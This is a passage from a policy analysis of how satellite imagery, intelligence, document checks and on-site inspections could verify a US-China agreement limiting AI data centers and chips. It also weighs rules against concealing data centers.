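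Declarations also need precise terms. The developer of the Ajman data center, for example, could say it had meant something else by "steel structures". The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages that analysts can track, from clearing the site through foundations, framing, roofing and cooling equipment to commissioning. If China had to declare which stage a site had reached, one dated picture could show that the declaration was wrong.

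### What the question would disclose

The American commissioner would hand over the building's coordinates, say when the cooling units appeared, and ask what the building was for and whether it held AI chips above the limit. The commissioner would not mention the 61 percent figure or the thermal images. It would also help to say from the start what would settle the matter, such as a count of the chips. In the dispute over the 9M729 missile, Russia could claim not to know what would satisfy the United States.

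The commissioner could attach a commercial satellite image. China could buy the same image, or one from another company, to check that nobody had altered it. Other countries could do this too, which is an advantage because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the difficulty third parties have in checking intelligence as one of the main drawbacks of using it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the provider and the sharpness, so even a poor country could afford an image of one building.

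A commercial image can replace a secret one if it would justify the question by itself. In the hypothetical case, a sharp commercial image is enough because it shows the cooling units. A government could find the site through secret sources and use public images only to discuss it.

The substitution fails when the building looks ordinary. Suppose an informant had pointed to a plain warehouse with no visible cooling. A commercial picture of its roof would prove nothing, and Chinese security officers would wonder how the Americans had picked that warehouse out of thousands. The United States could wait until something visible changed, or it could ask about several buildings at once, including the warehouse. Asking about several would hide the source better but use up the commission's time on sites nobody suspected.

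Even ordering a new image reveals to the seller which place interests the buyer. A government could reduce this risk by buying archived images or pictures of the whole district. At the prices the Federation gives, 100 square kilometres would cost between $1,500 and a few tens of thousands of dollars.

China would also learn that cooling equipment had revealed the building, and might hide that equipment better next time. This loss is probably small, because Epoch AI has published the method in detail, so a government that wanted to hide a data center would already know to start with the cooling.

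### Answers that could close the matter

Suppose China replies within five days that a video company runs the building as a data center, with ordinary servers and 2,000 AI chips, which is below the limit. Everything the Americans have seen fits this answer, so more pictures of the cooling units would not help them decide whether to believe it.

China could help somewhat by supplying documents such as building permits, the electricity contract and invoices for the servers. If an innocent owner could produce convincing papers 90 percent of the time and a guilty one 30 percent of the time, convincing papers would lower the probability that the site is an undeclared data center from 61 to 34 percent. That is still too high to close the question, because a government that hides a data center can also forge invoices. The papers would be worth more if the Americans could compare serial numbers on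 them with the manufacturers' sales records.

A visit would be far more convincing. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately, without waiting for new technology, if the host let them in. They would not have to open every rack. Suppose the building has 10,000 racks and that 10,000 hidden H100s fill about 300 of them. If inspectors open 100 racks at random, their chance of finding at least one with hidden chips is

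1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If they find none, the probability falls from 34 percent to below 3 percent, and the United States could reasonably close the matter.

The owner might remove the chips before the inspectors arrive. The draft agreement on superintelligence gives the host 24 hours to grant access, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Removing 51,000 chips in a day would be difficult, because at eight chips per server the owner would have to move more than 6,000 servers. Ten thousand chips would fit in 1,250 servers, which a determined owner might be able to move if nobody were watching the site.

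A count also describes only the day of the visit. The video company could replace its servers with AI chips a month later, so the parties might agree on metering as well. An ordinary electricity meter would reveal some changes. Ten thousand additional H100s would draw about 13 megawatts, or 12 percent of the power the building's computers use. But if the owner switched off enough ordinary servers to offset that, the meter would show no change. The parties would need cameras or occasional return visits to catch this.

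A meter that recorded the computing itself would be better, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at the quality an agreement would need. Engineers are working on related tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200s that intercepts the data passing between chips and repeats some of the calculations to check what the owner declared. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful, and its pilot is far smaller than a building with 10,000 racks. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing such mechanisms against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. The published results include failures, which is a good sign.

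If the visit found 12,000 AI chips when China had declared 2,000, the commission would still have something to discuss. The local operator might have misreported the number, and China could correct the entry. The United States would presumably want to know why the papers had looked so convincing.

### If the host refuses

China might refuse the visit. If a government hiding a data center would refuse 60 percent of the time and an innocent one 20 percent, a refusal brings the probability of a hidden data center back up from 34 to 61 percent. Innocent governments do refuse, because a building may contain military computers or a company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that the parties could either presume that a refusal indicates a violation or make the refusal itself a violation of the procedures. The second option is probably safer, because everyone can see that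 a refusal took place without knowing what is in the building.

The draft agreement on superintelligence calls its visits "challenge inspections", but each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union offered a similar arrangement during the SALT talks. *Article X*, a version of the same text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, requires only a majority. On a council of two, both members would still have to agree, so the change would matter only once the council had more members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

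The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year on each party's territory. If analysts identified hundreds of suspicious buildings, they would have to rule out most of them by asking questions and checking the answers. A commission would be useful for this even between parties that had agreed to inspections.

For sensitive sites such as military data centers, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. According to its commentary, unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Such treatment could also give a party a reason to label its most suspicious building as military.

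### Rules that would keep data centers visible

The American question in the hypothetical case depended on cooling units that China had left in the open. Negotiators could try to write an agreement that keeps them visible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared in November 2025 and again in conference proceedings in July 2026, takes its bans on interference and deliberate concealment nearly word for word from the ABM Treaty, but leaves out the treaty's exemption for current construction practices. The omission makes the ban stronger on paper, but it might cause disputes from the first day. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, and some substations in the Gulf are indoors. The builders had ordinary reasons for these designs, but because they chose them deliberately, the designs could be disputed as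 deliberate concealment.

Other proposals are harder to compare on this point. Of the eight sets in *How to Catch a GPU*, six include challenge inspections and seven include on-site inspectors. The paper has no category for rules on concealment and leaves dispute handling to later research.

The draft's general ban does not name any equipment. A more specific rule could forbid owners from covering cooling units or piping heat into a river without telling the other party. But exposed cooling units are easy to attack, and a few drones might shut down a data center without touching a computer. Hiding the units from satellites would do little to stop another major power, which probably knows where they are, but it might protect them from less capable attackers. Owners may also enclose the units to reduce noise for neighbours. The rule could allow covers if the owner announced them and accepted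 a visit, much as START allowed shelters at bases that inspectors could enter.

The parties could also announce data centers, and their planned power, before construction begins. In the hypothetical case, the unexplained building would then have clearly breached the notice rule if it was a data center. Developers would object that the notices revealed their plans to competitors. Security services might worry more that a foreign agency that knew the site's purpose could try to plant devices in the walls or equipment during construction. Keeping the notices confidential would address the developers' objection better than the security services' concern.

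A third possibility is to keep AI chips and ordinary servers in separate buildings, so that nobody could pass off a data center full of AI chips as a video company's servers. The draft asks parties to avoid mixing the two, though its commentary concedes that this may not be worth the inconvenience. The commentary also says that concentrated chips are easier to "surveil and disable if necessary", and elsewhere the draft permits military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. The strongest security objection to the draft's visibility rules is that data centers, unlike Soviet silos, are not hardened against attack. A government might well hesitate to gather its AI chips in a few known places under an agreement that sets out when others may attack them.

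Monitoring some hiding places would require instruments on site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that parties could agree to host small underwater microphones where someone might build a seabed data center. It describes both the microphones and underwater drones as promising, because maintaining such a site might make detectable noise. Navies would probably resist, since the microphones may also detect submarines.

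A ban on interfering with NTM could also end up protecting hacking. *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines NTM to include "cyber" and "signals" capabilities as well as satellites and aircraft, so a company that blocked a foreign hacker might seem to be violating the agreement. The draft protects only NTM that operate in accordance with international law, but states disagree about whether that law allows spying by computer. The SALT negotiators left NTM undefined partly to avoid such arguments. For AI, a short list of protected methods would probably work better. Both countries could promise not to jam or dazzle satellites over data centers, and could leave hacking out of the agreement, which would neither protect nor stop it.

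### Should intelligence only trigger inspections?

Most writers on AI verification want intelligence to support other methods, and their usual model is nuclear non-proliferation. As Baker describes it, intelligence agencies volunteer tips about suspected secret facilities, and international inspectors then investigate. The commentary on the draft agreement on superintelligence cites Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium as cases where states supplied intelligence and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed it up.

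The history also shows how much inspectors need such tips. Baker reports that the agency's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Every secret programme the system missed was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon, but the failure in Iraq led governments to strengthen the rules considerably.

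The case for using intelligence mainly as a trigger is convincing for limits on training, because too much stays hidden inside a data center for a satellite image to show whether a training run is legal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that national intelligence, if states implemented it fully, could verify compliance by itself, but that judgement also covers informants and hacking, and the paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

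Intelligence might be enough for a more modest agreement. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked some arms treaties only with satellites and presumably spies. An AI agreement checked this way would have to limit something equally visible. Suppose two countries agreed to build no data center campus with more than 1 gigawatt of IT power. Given Epoch AI's usual margin of error, an estimate of 1.2 gigawatts would not settle whether a campus exceeded the limit, but an estimate of 2 gigawatts would be hard to explain away. A campus that large would also be hard to hide.

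But such a limit would restrain buildings more than AI. If chips continue to deliver 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, a campus at the limit could hold 6.5 times as much computing capacity after four years. A developer could also connect two campuses that were each within the limit.

Intelligence would be better suited to checking an exchange of information than a limit. The draft's appendix describes six stages that could lead to a full agreement, as a scenario rather than a recommendation. In the second stage, before any limits apply, the United States and China give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers. They also announce major training runs in advance. Each country's intelligence agencies could check the locations and, roughly, the capacities, so a party that left a gigawatt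 campus off its list would have to expect a question about it. The agencies could do much less to check the announcements of training runs.

Baker's history gives some support to starting small. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A weak agreement can create more confidence than it deserves, as the early inspections in Iraq did, but this is less likely if the parties promise only what their agencies can check.

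Even an agreement without inspections would produce answers, which analysts could record. After a few years of asking about unlisted buildings, they would know how often such buildings had turned out to be data centers and would no longer have to start from a guess like 5 percent.
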